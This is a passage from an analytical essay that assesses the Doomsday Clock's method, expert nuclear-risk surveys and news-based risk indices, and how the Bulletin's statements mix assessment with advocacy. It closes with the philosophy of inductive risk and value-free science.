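A panel with different politics might also set the clock differently. *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that an "overwhelmingly liberal interpretation of world events" was driving the clock forward. It said the board treated the United States as the main source of instability and ignored American efforts to restrain its adversaries. Heritage has its own politics, and the complaint does not show that the board was mistaken, but it does suggest that a panel of conservative defence analysts would have chosen a different time after the same year's events. Unlike a thermometer reading, a judgement about whether a missile deployment deters war or provokes it may depend on the politics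 of the person making it.

Asking many people for numerical estimates is one way to find out how much the choice of panel matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) ran a pilot study to see how far skilled forecasters and subject experts agree on the probability of nuclear use and of escalation afterwards. Its researchers treated the amount of disagreement as a finding in itself because it gives some sense of how uncertain the forecasts are.

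The clock fails most clearly on calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. A clock setting doesn't specify an event or a date, so no outcome can prove it wrong. For example, if civilisation survives to 2050, that won't show that the 2026 setting of 85 seconds to midnight was mistaken.

Probabilities are easier to score, but the gain is small for rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a nuclear catastrophe a 5 percent chance by 2045 and another gives it 1 percent. If it does not happen, the first had given that outcome a 95 percent chance and the second 99 percent, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of only 1.04. If it does happen, the evidence favours the first by a factor of five, but that evidence arrives only after the catastrophe. A 2005 survey of 79 security specialists was similarly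 hard to test. Their median forecast was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but a 20 percent forecast implies an 80 percent chance of that outcome.

Researchers address this problem by also asking smaller questions. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters about human extinction, but also whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or by 2030. Older long-range forecasts can also be checked once enough time has passed. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 with later events.

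The Bulletin could add a few dated forecasts to each statement, for example on whether any country will test a nuclear weapon within two years. After a decade, readers would have some evidence of how well the board predicts such events. Holz has acknowledged that experts can be bad at forecasting. He said in an interview that anyone who had tried to predict the present state of AI five, ten or twenty years earlier would probably have been completely wrong.

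The Bulletin is more open about disagreement from outsiders than about disagreement among its own board members. It published *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight* (Vaidyanathan, 2022), an essay about a student ethics competition in which the Clock's setting was up for debate. But the board announces one time on behalf of all its members and does not report how many wanted to move the hand further or leave it alone. Kennette Benedict's account of the doubts about adding climate change in 2007 came in an interview eighteen years later.

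The one-second move of January 2025 could mean that everyone on the board thought the world had become very slightly more dangerous, or that half of them wanted to move the hand several seconds and the other half did not want to move it at all. The announcement would look the same either way, but readers would have more reason to worry if the board was split, because half the experts would have seen a serious deterioration.

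### The complaint that the clock has no method

Several critics have attacked the lack of a published method. Ball asked where the Bulletin's "formal methodology" was and whether it had been peer reviewed. Alex Barasch complained in Slate that the Bulletin neither explained its method nor tried to quantify it. Vaughan (2020), in *The Doomsday Clock Robs Us of Political Agency*, called the methodology "opaque". He thought it strange that the public should trust that the settings were carefully reasoned when the artist had chosen the first one for its looks. He also wrongly credited the setting to the Elders, a group of former world leaders, two of whom, Mary Robinson and Ban Ki-moon, had appeared at the announcement that month.

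Specialists make this complaint too. In 2020 the host of a national security podcast said on Twitter that the clock added little of value, then arranged a debate, War on the Rocks' *The Method (or Madness) of Counting the Seconds to Doomsday*. Jon Wolfsthal and Sharon Squassoni, both members of the Science and Security Board, defended the clock. Miles Pomper, a nonproliferation specialist at the James Martin Center, and Benjamin H. Friedman, from the think tank Defense Priorities, argued against it. The host admitted to being a biased moderator. When asked about method, Bronson and Mecklin usually answer for the Bulletin that the setting is expert judgement.

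That answers only half of Ball's question, since a method can be either a formula or a procedure that other people can inspect. The Bulletin has a good excuse for lacking a formula. The National Academies committee spent seven months in classified meetings studying how the US government assesses nuclear risks, and found few attempts to judge the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception was at US Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for the country's nuclear forces. Its analysts assess the risk that deterrence will fail against each nuclear-armed adversary and update their assessments daily, and the commander sends a summary to the secretary of defense every week. The president received at least two briefings on these assessments early in the Ukraine crisis. Like the Bulletin's judgements, they are qualitative, even though the command has access to secret intelligence.

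The committee still wanted Strategic Command to share its method more widely within the government, and said that other experts could critically review its general approach. The Bulletin has much less reason for secrecy than Strategic Command, which has sources to protect, so Ball's demand for outside review is fair even though nobody could give him a formula. The board could ask every member for a written estimate before the discussion and again afterwards, and publish both ranges without names. It could still announce a single time for the headlines.

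### The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, and the Open Nuclear Network, which works on reducing nuclear risk, collected such numbers in a 2024 survey. Williams and colleagues first interviewed thirteen specialists, including Wolfsthal, to find questions on which experts disagree. They then recruited participants by emailing 514 people who worked on nuclear policy and advertising through professional organisations. Participants needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. A total of 110 experts completed the first part, along with 41 "superforecasters", people who had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in earlier forecasting tournaments.

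The researchers asked everyone the same main question: how likely is it that, before 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than ten million people within a five-year period? The median answer was 5 percent among experts, 1 percent among superforecasters, and 10 percent in a separate sample of the American public. The table lists these results with those of earlier surveys and also gives each median as a constant chance per year.

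| Year | Who answered | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | 79 security specialists | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | 12 experts | Nuclear weapons reduce world population by at least 10% by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Same event | 1.8% | 0.06% |
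| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | Same event | 1% | 0.05% |

The table shows that superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts in both years in which researchers asked the two groups the same question. In 2024, the experts' estimate was five times the superforecasters'. The table does not show that nuclear danger has fallen since 2005, because the estimates are for different events, and a single nuclear attack is far more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity.

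Survey participants also forecast the risk of catastrophe under two assumptions, that a given event had happened and that it had not. For the median participant, violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it and that an Iranian nuclear bomb would raise it by half. Another North Korean nuclear test would not change the median forecast, whereas North Korea's first test was a main reason the Bulletin moved the clock in 2007. Both judgements can be right, because a country's first test is more significant than a later one, but only the survey quantifies the effect of such an event.

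The researchers also required participants to count only what a policy itself would cause. An arms treaty can lower the danger by limiting weapons, but its signing is also a sign that two governments are getting on better. The clock's big moves away from midnight in 1963 and 1991, when the superpowers signed treaties, do not separate the treaties' effects from the improvement in relations. The median expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25 percent, and that six policies together would halve it.

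Nobody can score the main forecast before 2045, so the researchers added questions with answers due in 2026 and 2030. They also asked participants to predict what the median expert would say. Earlier research had found that forecasts collected this way can be as accurate as those rewarded for matching real events.

More funding would not fully fix the survey's weaknesses. Few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the feared wars would start. Forty percent of the experts were aged 20 to 34, and 93 percent of the superforecasters were men. The main result covers only nuclear weapons, whereas the clock also covers climate change and new technologies. The 5 percent figure is still an opinion, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a number can make an estimate seem more certain than it is and that earlier forecasts of catastrophe have differed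 by several orders of magnitude.

The clock has one advantage over the survey, because the board makes its judgement again every year. The survey's results were discussed at a Harvard Kennedy School seminar in October 2025, *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), with the same medians of 5 and 1 percent. Respondents had rated two much-debated reforms as relatively unimportant: a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and an end to the US president's sole authority to launch them. But they answered in 2024, and the board has moved the hand twice since then. The survey has not been repeated, so it cannot show whether the experts' estimates have risen too.

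### Counting newspaper articles

The Geopolitical Risk Index uses a count of newspaper articles instead of a panel. Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello, economists at the US Federal Reserve, describe it in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (2022). A computer searches newspaper archives for articles that mention wars, terrorism, military build-ups or nuclear threats together with words that signal danger or conflict. It then calculates the share of each month's articles that match. The economists scale this share so that its average over a base period is 100. An index of 200 means the share is twice that average.

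The main series begins in 1985 and uses ten newspapers from the United States, Britain and Canada. A longer series goes back to 1900 and uses three American newspapers. The economists also publish separate figures for threats and actual violence, so readers can tell which of the two a month's coverage was about.

The index does very well on two of the four tests. Anyone with access to the archives can trace a rise to particular articles, and another team that ran the same search would get the same number. Because it is monthly, it can also pick up crises that begin and end between two settings of the Doomsday Clock. It jumps in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when the Clock did not move. Economists can compare the index with later events, and Caldara and Iacoviello found that high readings tend to precede lower investment and employment.

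The index counts what newspapers print, so it does not measure catastrophic danger. Editors give more space to a terrorist attack at home than to a distant border war between nuclear powers. The index rose steeply after the attacks of September 2001, which killed thousands of people but did not bring the world close to nuclear war. It also misses events that journalists do not know about. In 1962, no newspaper could report that a Soviet submarine had nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. If governments let an arms treaty lapse in a quiet month, the index may hardly move, even though the lapse may have increased the continuous danger that Eugene Rabinowitch wanted the clock to show.

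## Where assessment ends and advocacy begins

The board's written reasons for the Clock's setting show where it stops describing a danger and starts arguing for a policy. In its January 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put temperature records, rebukes to world leaders and advice to Congress within a few paragraphs of each other. Most phrases in the statement are easy to classify as assessment or advocacy. The difficult ones read as statements of fact but depend on a theory about what makes governments arm themselves or go to war.

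### Sorting the 2026 statement

Readers can classify a phrase as an assessment, an evaluation or a recommendation by asking what they would have to dispute to reject it. To reject an assessment, they must dispute the facts or their causes. They can accept every fact and still reject an evaluation if they apply a different standard. They can reject a recommendation even if they also accept the standard, because they may prefer another way of meeting it. The table applies this test to the nuclear and climate passages.

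| Phrase | Kind | What a critic would dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide "rising to 150 percent of preindustrial levels" | Assessment | The measurements |
| New START, the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, "is set to expire" | Assessment | The treaty's end date |
| Three regional conflicts "all threatening to escalate" | Assessment | How likely each conflict was to spread |
| Climate responses went from "wholly insufficient to profoundly destructive" | Evaluation | The standard for an adequate response |
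| Leaders have grown "complacent and indifferent" | Evaluation | Whether their conduct deserves blame |
| Congress can "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy" | Recommendation | Whether Congress should reverse the policy |
| Nuclear states can "avoid destabilizing investments in missile defense" | Recommendation | Whether going without such defences is wise |
| "Citizens must insist they do so" | Recommendation to campaign | Whether citizens should press their leaders |

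The carbon dioxide figure is the clearest assessment. In its detailed climate pages, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put the figure at 152 percent of the 1750 level and linked to the World Meteorological Organization, so anyone can check it. The phrase "profoundly destructive" is an evaluation. A voter could agree that the Trump administration has cut climate programmes and that emissions will be higher as a result, and still think cheap fuel is worth the extra emissions. The call on Congress goes further because it specifies who should act and what they should do. It also condemns an energy policy by calling it a "war".

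A statement can be an assessment and still be arguable. The board wrote that none of the last three UN climate summits had "emphasized" phasing out fossil fuels. Yet at the first of those summits, in Dubai in 2023, governments agreed to transition away from fossil fuels. The board's statement is true only if that agreement does not count as emphasising a phase-out.

The main statement lists actions that governments "can" take and that "could pull humanity back from the brink". Taken literally, this is an assessment that the danger would fall if governments took those actions. The companion page on nuclear risk, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), shows that the board also meant to recommend action. There, the board wrote that the American and Russian governments "should agree" to keep within New START's main limits and that all nuclear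 adversaries "must open dialogues".

The board also gave an evaluation as its reason for the setting, writing that it moved the hand "because of this failure of leadership". This phrase combines an assessment, that leaders' conduct increased the danger, with an evaluation, that they are to blame for it. If a dam inspector skips his inspections, the town below is in more danger whether he was lazy or his employer had given him too many dams. Only the added danger is relevant to where the hand should stand, so the board could have named the decisions that increased the risk and left out the blame.

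The board's appeal to citizens comes closest to campaigning, and it was more specific in earlier years. In 2019 the board gave citizens a slogan for social media, #RewindTheDoomsdayClock. In 2021 it told them to "organize and demand" a change of priorities through public protests and at the ballot box.

### Differences between the main statement and the detailed pages

The Bulletin publishes a short main statement together with longer pages on each danger, and the main statement is sometimes more alarming. In the main statement, the board wrote that competition among the major powers "has become a full-blown arms race". On the nuclear page, published the same day, it wrote that the competition "is showing signs of becoming" one.

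The detailed climate pages report that wind and solar power had record growth in 2024, that renewables' share of the world's electricity overtook coal's in the first half of 2025, and that China's carbon dioxide emissions have levelled off and will probably fall. The climate passage in the main statement omits all of this and lists only "adverse trends", followed by criticism of governments.

Neither difference involves an evaluative word, so sorting phrases one by one would miss both. The board can fairly say that its main statement exists to explain why the hand moved towards midnight, and that the rest of the material is publicly available. This is a reasonable defence for leaving out the good news about solar power, but a poor one for leaving out the doubt about the arms race, which would have taken only three more words to include.

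Speakers at the announcement can drop more of the caution. Daniel Holz, the board's chair, said that once New START expired there would be "nothing preventing a runaway nuclear arms race", according to University of Chicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). The expiry date was a fact, but the statement also implies that only the treaty was holding the two countries back. This is a large causal claim, because money and factory capacity also limit how many weapons a country can build.

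### The Golden Dome

The hardest claim to classify is about the Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system that would include interceptors in space. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that the system was "increasing the probability of conflict in space" and would probably contribute to a new arms race there. This is an assessment because it contains no praise or blame and could turn out to be false. But nobody has measured the probability of conflict in space, and much of the support for the claim comes from a theory of deterrence.

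The theory assumes that nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could retaliate. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack would leave the victim with 100. A defence able to stop 100 warheads would do little against a full attack, but it could stop the whole retaliation. The rival without a defence therefore has a reason to build more missiles. In a crisis it also has a reason to fire early, before it loses the ones it has.

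Supporters of missile defence argue instead that the Golden Dome could make war less likely, because an attacker who can't tell which warheads will get through is less likely to attack. They also argue that even a partial defence might stop a few missiles from North Korea, or one launched by mistake.

In its longer pages on technology, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that missile defences are "at best only partially effective" and that they provoke the other side to build more offensive weapons. Both claims can be true if Russian and Chinese planners prepare for the worst, as military planners often do, and so respond even to a shield that hardly works. The board also reported that leaders of the US Space Force now discuss the interceptors as part of how the United States would fight in space. This is direct evidence for the claim about conflict in space, whereas the claim about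 an arms race depends on a theory of deterrence.

The same pages include the supporters' argument that cheaper launches and better sensors have changed what is possible since President Reagan's space-based missile defence plan of the 1980s. The main statement leaves this argument out, so most readers will see the claim presented as fact.

The Bulletin has consistently opposed missile defence for more than fifty years. It moved the hand away from midnight in 1972, when the superpowers agreed to limit such defences along with their offensive missiles. It moved the hand toward midnight in 1984, citing Reagan's plans among its reasons, and again in 2002, after the United States announced that it would leave the 1972 treaty on defences. In 2014 the board called on the United States and Russia to "scrap their missile defense programs" (Mecklin, 2014). Either a well-supported theory or a settled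 policy would produce this consistency, so the record alone can't show which one guides the board.

### The problem of counting policies as evidence

The Golden Dome is one case of a general problem. It is possible to set it out as an argument:

1. Government policies change the risk of catastrophe.
2. An indicator of that risk must therefore count them.
3. Judging what a policy does to the risk requires a theory of cause and effect, and experts dispute the theory.
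4. So the setting takes a position on policy, even if the written statement recommends nothing.

If the argument is sound, the clock would still be political even without any recommendations in the Bulletin's statement. Nobody in the dispute denies that policies change the risk, but they disagree about what follows from that.

The Heritage Foundation comes close to saying that an indicator need not count policies. It praises the Bulletin's early scientists for moving the hand "in accordance with the advancement of weapons", citing 1974, when both superpowers were fitting several warheads to a single missile. Deterrence theory explains why these missiles were dangerous. One could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gave an advantage to whoever fired first. A clock that followed only weapons would therefore still depend on that theory, even if it seemed more scientific. The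 worry about missile defence also starts from the advantage of striking first. Heritage also complains that the board ignores American efforts to restrain adversaries. Those efforts are policies, so Heritage can't consistently ask the board to give credit for them and to leave policies out.

Defenders of the clock are more likely to deny that the causal theory is in dispute. David Titley, a retired rear admiral on the board, took this line on climate change, saying that the physics of the carbon cycle is "neither liberal nor conservative in character", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017). He was right about the physics, since burning more fossil fuel warms the planet whatever anyone's politics, but how a particular law affects the amount people burn is a question for economists. Nuclear strategy has no starting point as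 well established as the physics of the carbon cycle, so the problem is much more serious for the clock's nuclear judgements than for its climate judgements.

The conclusion is also too strong, because a board can judge a policy dangerous without opposing it. Its members could judge that sending long-range missiles to Ukraine raises the danger of nuclear war and still favour sending them because they think the defence of Ukraine is worth a small extra risk.

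The argument does support the weaker conclusion that when a board moves the hand because of a disputed policy, it takes a side in a disagreement among experts about the policy's effects. Readers will often read this as a verdict on the policy too, because the clock shows danger but not what might justify accepting it. The Bulletin encourages this interpretation by following its settings with recommendations consistent with such a verdict.

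### Treaties in 1963

In October 1963, Eugene Rabinowitch moved the hand of the Doomsday Clock back five minutes for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, though he had left it alone after the Cuban missile crisis. The move shows how much a policy can count in setting the Clock. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has since published dozens of articles on the crisis, and its *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) acknowledged that the world had been closer to full-scale nuclear war than people thought at the time.

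The Partial Test Ban Treaty destroyed no weapons and allowed underground tests, so Rabinowitch could justify moving the Clock back five minutes only if he had a theory of how the treaty would reduce the danger. In its timeline, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the treaty as the first concrete progress in slowing the arms race and a sign that the American and Soviet governments knew they had to work together. Some experts disagreed at the time, including the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb. He urged the US Senate to reject the treaty because he thought it would hold back American missile defences. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

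That vote suggests that Rabinowitch's theory had broad support, including among people outside the disarmament movement he helped lead. It does not show that the treaty reduced the danger as much as he thought. By 1968 the hand was back at seven minutes to midnight, after France and China had developed nuclear weapons and wars had spread in Asia and the Middle East. Still, he was judging a treaty that governments had already signed, so his judgment had a stronger basis than the board's did in 2010.

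### Hopes in 2010

In January 2010, a year after Barack Obama became US president, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board moved the Doomsday Clock from five minutes to midnight to six. In *The Trouble with Doomsday* (2017), Michael Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, objected that the Bulletin had rewarded Obama for things it merely expected him to do. He compared the decision to the Nobel Peace Prize that Obama had received as a "down payment" on future achievements. He thought the Bulletin was trying to encourage a policy it liked, which he called "not analysis but political advocacy."

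The hand went back by one minute, though Rühle wrote that it had gone back by "several minutes". According to Physics Today's *Doomsday Clock now at 6 minutes to midnight* (2010), the board wrote that it moved the hand "only one additional minute" to emphasise how much remained to be done.

Some of the evidence supports him. Reason's *Doomsday Clock Update* quotes the board as calling a change in American foreign policy, "brought about in part by the election of Obama", a key to the new era of cooperation. The board also wrote that leaders of nuclear states were cooperating to "vastly reduce their arsenals", and then urged the United States and Russia to finish negotiating the treaty that would make those reductions. It described this cooperation, along with efforts to secure bomb-making material, as the first since 1945, although the Bulletin had moved the hand back seven minutes in 1991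 because the same two powers were making deep cuts to their arsenals.

Other evidence counts against him. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center reported that the board cited efforts Obama had already begun, including arms talks with Russia, negotiations with Iran and a programme to secure loose nuclear material within four years. The board was also responding to the Copenhagen climate conference, where, in its view, rich and poor countries accepted responsibility for their emissions for the first time. Scientific American's *Making Good Time* reported that the board also warned the danger could grow again if governments broke their promises. In 2012, with Obama still in office, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists undid the one-minute change because the trend had not continued, or had reversed, in many areas, even though the new arms treaty the board had hoped for had been ratified by then.

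Relying on expected events isn't advocacy in itself. A bank that lends to someone with a signed job offer is counting on future wages, but it is still assessing the borrower. Rühle's charge requires that the board moved the hand in order to encourage Obama, and he gives no direct evidence of this motive. The board was more enthusiastic than the facts justified, but over-optimism would explain that just as well.

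### Words in 2017

The board made a similar bet in the opposite direction on 26 January 2017, six days after Donald Trump became president, when it moved the hand from three minutes to midnight to two and a half. Members of the Bulletin disagreed about how much of this was due to Trump. In its press release, the Bulletin said that the board had acted "in part" on the words of a single person. Lawrence Krauss and Titley wrote in *Thanks to Trump, the Doomsday Clock Advances Toward Midnight* (The New York Times, 2017) that it had acted "largely because of the statements of a single person". Drollette (2017) repeated the stronger version in a notice with the same title on the Bulletin's website.

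Whether the board acted "in part" or "largely" on Trump's words matters because there was plenty of other evidence. North Korea had carried out two nuclear tests in 2016. India and Pakistan faced each other across the border in Kashmir after an attack on Indian army bases, and arms talks between the United States and Russia had stopped. The climate news was slightly better than the year before, since global emissions had been flat. Without Trump's words, a board that acted on them "in part" could still have moved the hand, while one that acted "largely" on them might have moved it less or not at all. Readers can't tell from the two accounts how much his words influenced the decision.

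A president's words can be evidence of danger because nuclear deterrence depends on what rivals believe about each other's threats. A president who talks about expanding his arsenal may therefore change what his rivals do. Hawks and doves both accept this, but they disagree about whether the change is for the better. A hawk may think that tough talk makes rivals cautious, while the board thought that Trump's talk had made a bad situation worse. Describing his remarks as "ill-considered comments" obscured this disagreement, because the description already contained the board's judgment.

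The board applied much the same rule to Obama and Trump. It moved the hand before most of either president's plans had become policy, and made the move small because so much remained uncertain. The moves were also similar in proportion to the time left. The board added one minute to five under Obama, a 20 percent change, and took half a minute from three under Trump, a 17 percent change. But it judged the two men's policies differently, and its critics see bias in that judgment.

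### The charge of one-sidedness

After the 2020 announcement, the Heritage Foundation said the board blamed the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran but ignored the deal's expiry clauses, which would eventually have let Iran enrich uranium without limits. It said the board criticised America's "bullying and derisive tone" but not Russia's long record of breaking treaties. It also complained that the board faulted Trump for failing to reach an agreement with North Korea, although North Korea had not tested a nuclear weapon for more than two years. It added that the Clock's hand had not moved when North Korea tested two nuclear weapons in 2016, while Obama was president.

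The complaint about 2016 is weak. The board sets the hand each January, and it listed both tests among its reasons for moving the hand forward in January 2017.

Events since 2020 support the board's view of the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal more than Heritage's. Heritage argued that, after withdrawing, the United States could use sanctions and the threat of punishment to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. Sanctions and threats did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. By 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for several weapons even without further enrichment, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. This does not prove that Iran would have held back under the deal.

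The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' record is the best evidence against the wider charge that its board simply favours Democrats. Six of the eight times the Clock's hand has moved away from midnight were under Republican presidents, and the largest of these moves was under George H. W. Bush. The Bulletin credits the leadership of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev for the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. It moved the hand towards midnight in 2012 and 2015 under Obama and in 2023 under Joe Biden. The time left to midnight fell by 40 percent over Obama's two terms, from five minutes to three, and by 44 percent in Trump's first term, from three minutes to 100 seconds.

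A board can be fair between parties and still favour one theory of security. Five of the eight moves away from midnight followed arms control or non-proliferation treaties, and the board cited talks on another treaty for its 2010 move. Under Republican presidents, the hand tended to move back after they signed treaties, not after they built defences. Rühle quotes the defence analyst Keith Payne, who wrote in 2010 that only nuclear tests and formal arms control seemed to have affected the clock. That is accurate for most of the moves away from midnight, but not for 1960, when the hand moved because the superpowers were avoiding direct confrontation, or for 1990, when it moved because Soviet control of eastern Europe was collapsing.

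The Bulletin says that public opposition to American nuclear weapons in western Europe inspired the 1987 treaty. A supporter of Reagan's policy could reply that the Soviet Union agreed to give up its missiles because the United States had put its own in Europe and so had something to trade. Both sides accept that the treaty made war less likely, but a board that believes the Bulletin's account will see the next deployment of missiles as a danger rather than as a way to get a treaty.

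The board's membership gives the charge some support that Heritage did not use. According to the biographies in the 2026 statement, at least five members held government posts under Obama or Biden, and the executive chair, Jerry Brown, once chaired California's Democratic Party. They list no political appointment under a Republican president. Officials who have negotiated arms treaties know things that outsiders do not, and several members have spent their working lives on strategy, which answers Rühle's complaint that the "atomic scientists" are physicists with no special knowledge of it. These careers don't make the members wrong, but people who have worked for the same policies are likely to share assumptions about them. Adding one or two members who favour missile defence would make the board state its grounds more carefully, even if they never changed the Clock's setting.

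### Open and stealth advocacy

Heritage's article ends with a different accusation. There is "no crime" in advocating a liberal agenda, it says, but it is dishonest to "mask such political advocacy under the guise of scientific authority". This is close to what the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. calls stealth advocacy. In his book *The Honest Broker* (2007), he describes four roles that a scientist can take in public debate, using the example of a visitor who asks where to eat:

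- The pure scientist explains the principles of nutrition and leaves the choice of restaurant to the visitor.
- The science arbiter answers factual questions, such as which restaurants are open and how far away they are.
- The issue advocate recommends a particular restaurant.
- The honest broker describes all the restaurants, so that the visitor can choose according to his own tastes.

Pielke thinks that all four roles are legitimate and that the right one depends on the problem. If a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive and the facts are fairly clear, so people mostly need information. In the abortion debate, people want different things, and no scientific finding will make them agree. He argues that when values conflict or the facts are very uncertain, information alone will not settle what to do, and scientists who want to take part should be either advocates or honest brokers.

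Nuclear danger resembles both cases. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a nuclear war, just as they want to survive a tornado, but experts disagree deeply about how to do it. That leaves the Science and Security Board to act as either an advocate or an honest broker, and it has chosen advocacy. An honest broker writing about missile defence would give readers several options, setting out what might follow from building the Golden Dome, limiting it or abandoning it. The board recommends only one option, advising states to avoid such investments.

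Stealth advocacy means arguing for a policy while claiming only to report the science. Pielke objects to it because, unlike open advocacy, it turns a political disagreement into a dispute about facts and leaves the public unable to tell whether they are hearing a political argument or a factual one.

By that standard, the charge does not fit the Bulletin as a whole. Alexandra Bell, its president, said in January 2026 that the clock is a metaphor for danger but "it's also a call to action", according to University of Chicago News. The Bulletin has long been open about this. In 2010 Krauss called on citizens to "raise their voices", even though the news that year was good. In 2014 the board addressed its announcement to the UN secretary-general and the members of the Security Council, and the press release listed the board's demands before the clock's time. The Associated Press called the Bulletin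 "a science-oriented advocacy group" in a 2026 story carried by PBS, *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight amid threats from AI, climate change*.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does not always describe itself as an advocate. In its 2017 statement, it called the clock a "globally recognized arbiter", a term that implies neutrality. In 2026 it called the clock a "universally recognized indicator" of the world's vulnerability and described itself as a media organisation "at our core". Some journalists also describe the Bulletin in neutral terms. The Walrus introduced it as a non-profit that "assesses global security issues", which is accurate but does not indicate that it also gives advice to Congress.

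Heritage's charge is therefore too broad, but it is partly justified for particular sentences. The demand that Congress repudiate a president's energy policy is plainly advocacy. The sentence about the Golden Dome is easier to mistake for a scientific finding, because the board put it among treaty dates and warhead programmes without saying that strategists dispute it. The members may sincerely believe it and not mean to hide the dispute, but a reader who trusts them as scientists will still accept one side of an argument about deterrence without learning that there is another.

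## Whether a risk judgement can be free of values

The board's sentence about the Golden Dome is an assessment that depends on a disputed theory. Some philosophers of science go further and argue that even a scientist with no policy to promote must use moral values in deciding what to report. This is largely true of a panel choosing a clock setting. But the need for such values does not by itself justify including policy recommendations in the announcement, though the Bulletin's defenders might argue that it does.

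Their target is the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether a scientific claim is supported. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, states it as a norm that scientists should follow "as much as possible", so an occasional lapse does not refute it. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, gives a democratic reason for it. Governments rely on scientific findings, so if experts' moral views shape those findings, a few experts will be setting goals that voters and their representatives should set.

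### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued against the ideal of value-free science by looking for a value judgement inside scientific method itself. Earlier critics had often pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and have human prejudices. Defenders of the ideal replied that choosing a problem comes before the scientific work begins, and that prejudice is a fault to keep to a minimum.

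Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as scientists, and not only as citizens or parents, because their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a moral question. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

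One of Rudner's examples comes from the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic explosion, the project's scientists had to accept that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wondered how high a probability they had demanded, why they had not demanded a higher one, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, together with the harm that either error would do. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) traces the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel.

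A little algebra shows how much can depend on it. Suppose a board must decide whether to issue a warning. A false alarm costs *a*, a missed warning costs *m*, and the probability that the danger is real is *p*. If the board warns, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *a*, because it loses something only if there was no danger. If it stays silent, its expected cost is *p* × *m*. Warning is the cheaper choice when

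*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*).

Now take two boards that have studied the same evidence and agree that the probability is 5 percent:

| | Board that fears silence more | Board that fears it less |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed warning | 99 times *a* | 9 times *a* |
| Threshold for warning | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost of warning at 5% | 0.95 *a* | 0.95 *a* |
| Expected cost of silence at 5% | 4.95 *a* | 0.45 *a* |
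| Decision | Warn | Stay silent |

Someone who heard only the announcements would think that the boards disagreed about the danger. The board that saw less danger could even be the one that warned. A board that accepted the superforecasters' 1 percent from the 2024 survey would warn if it thought a missed warning 199 times as bad as a false alarm, since its threshold would be 0.5 percent. A board that accepted the experts' 5 percent but thought a missed warning only nine times as bad would say nothing, since its threshold would be 10 percent.

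The formula assumes that a warning always prevents the catastrophe. If a warning has only a one in ten chance of doing so, staying silent loses only a tenth of *m*. The threshold for the more fearful board then rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent, so at a risk of 5 percent it should stay silent too. The decision therefore also depends on how well warnings work, a factual question that nobody has answered for the Doomsday Clock. A board also cannot assume that false alarms do little harm, as the "missile gap" scare showed.

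### Reporting a probability instead

The philosopher Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires judging how serious a mistake would be. He concluded that scientists should therefore stop accepting hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. The probability that the vaccine is safe may be high enough to justify giving it to the monkey but not to the child.

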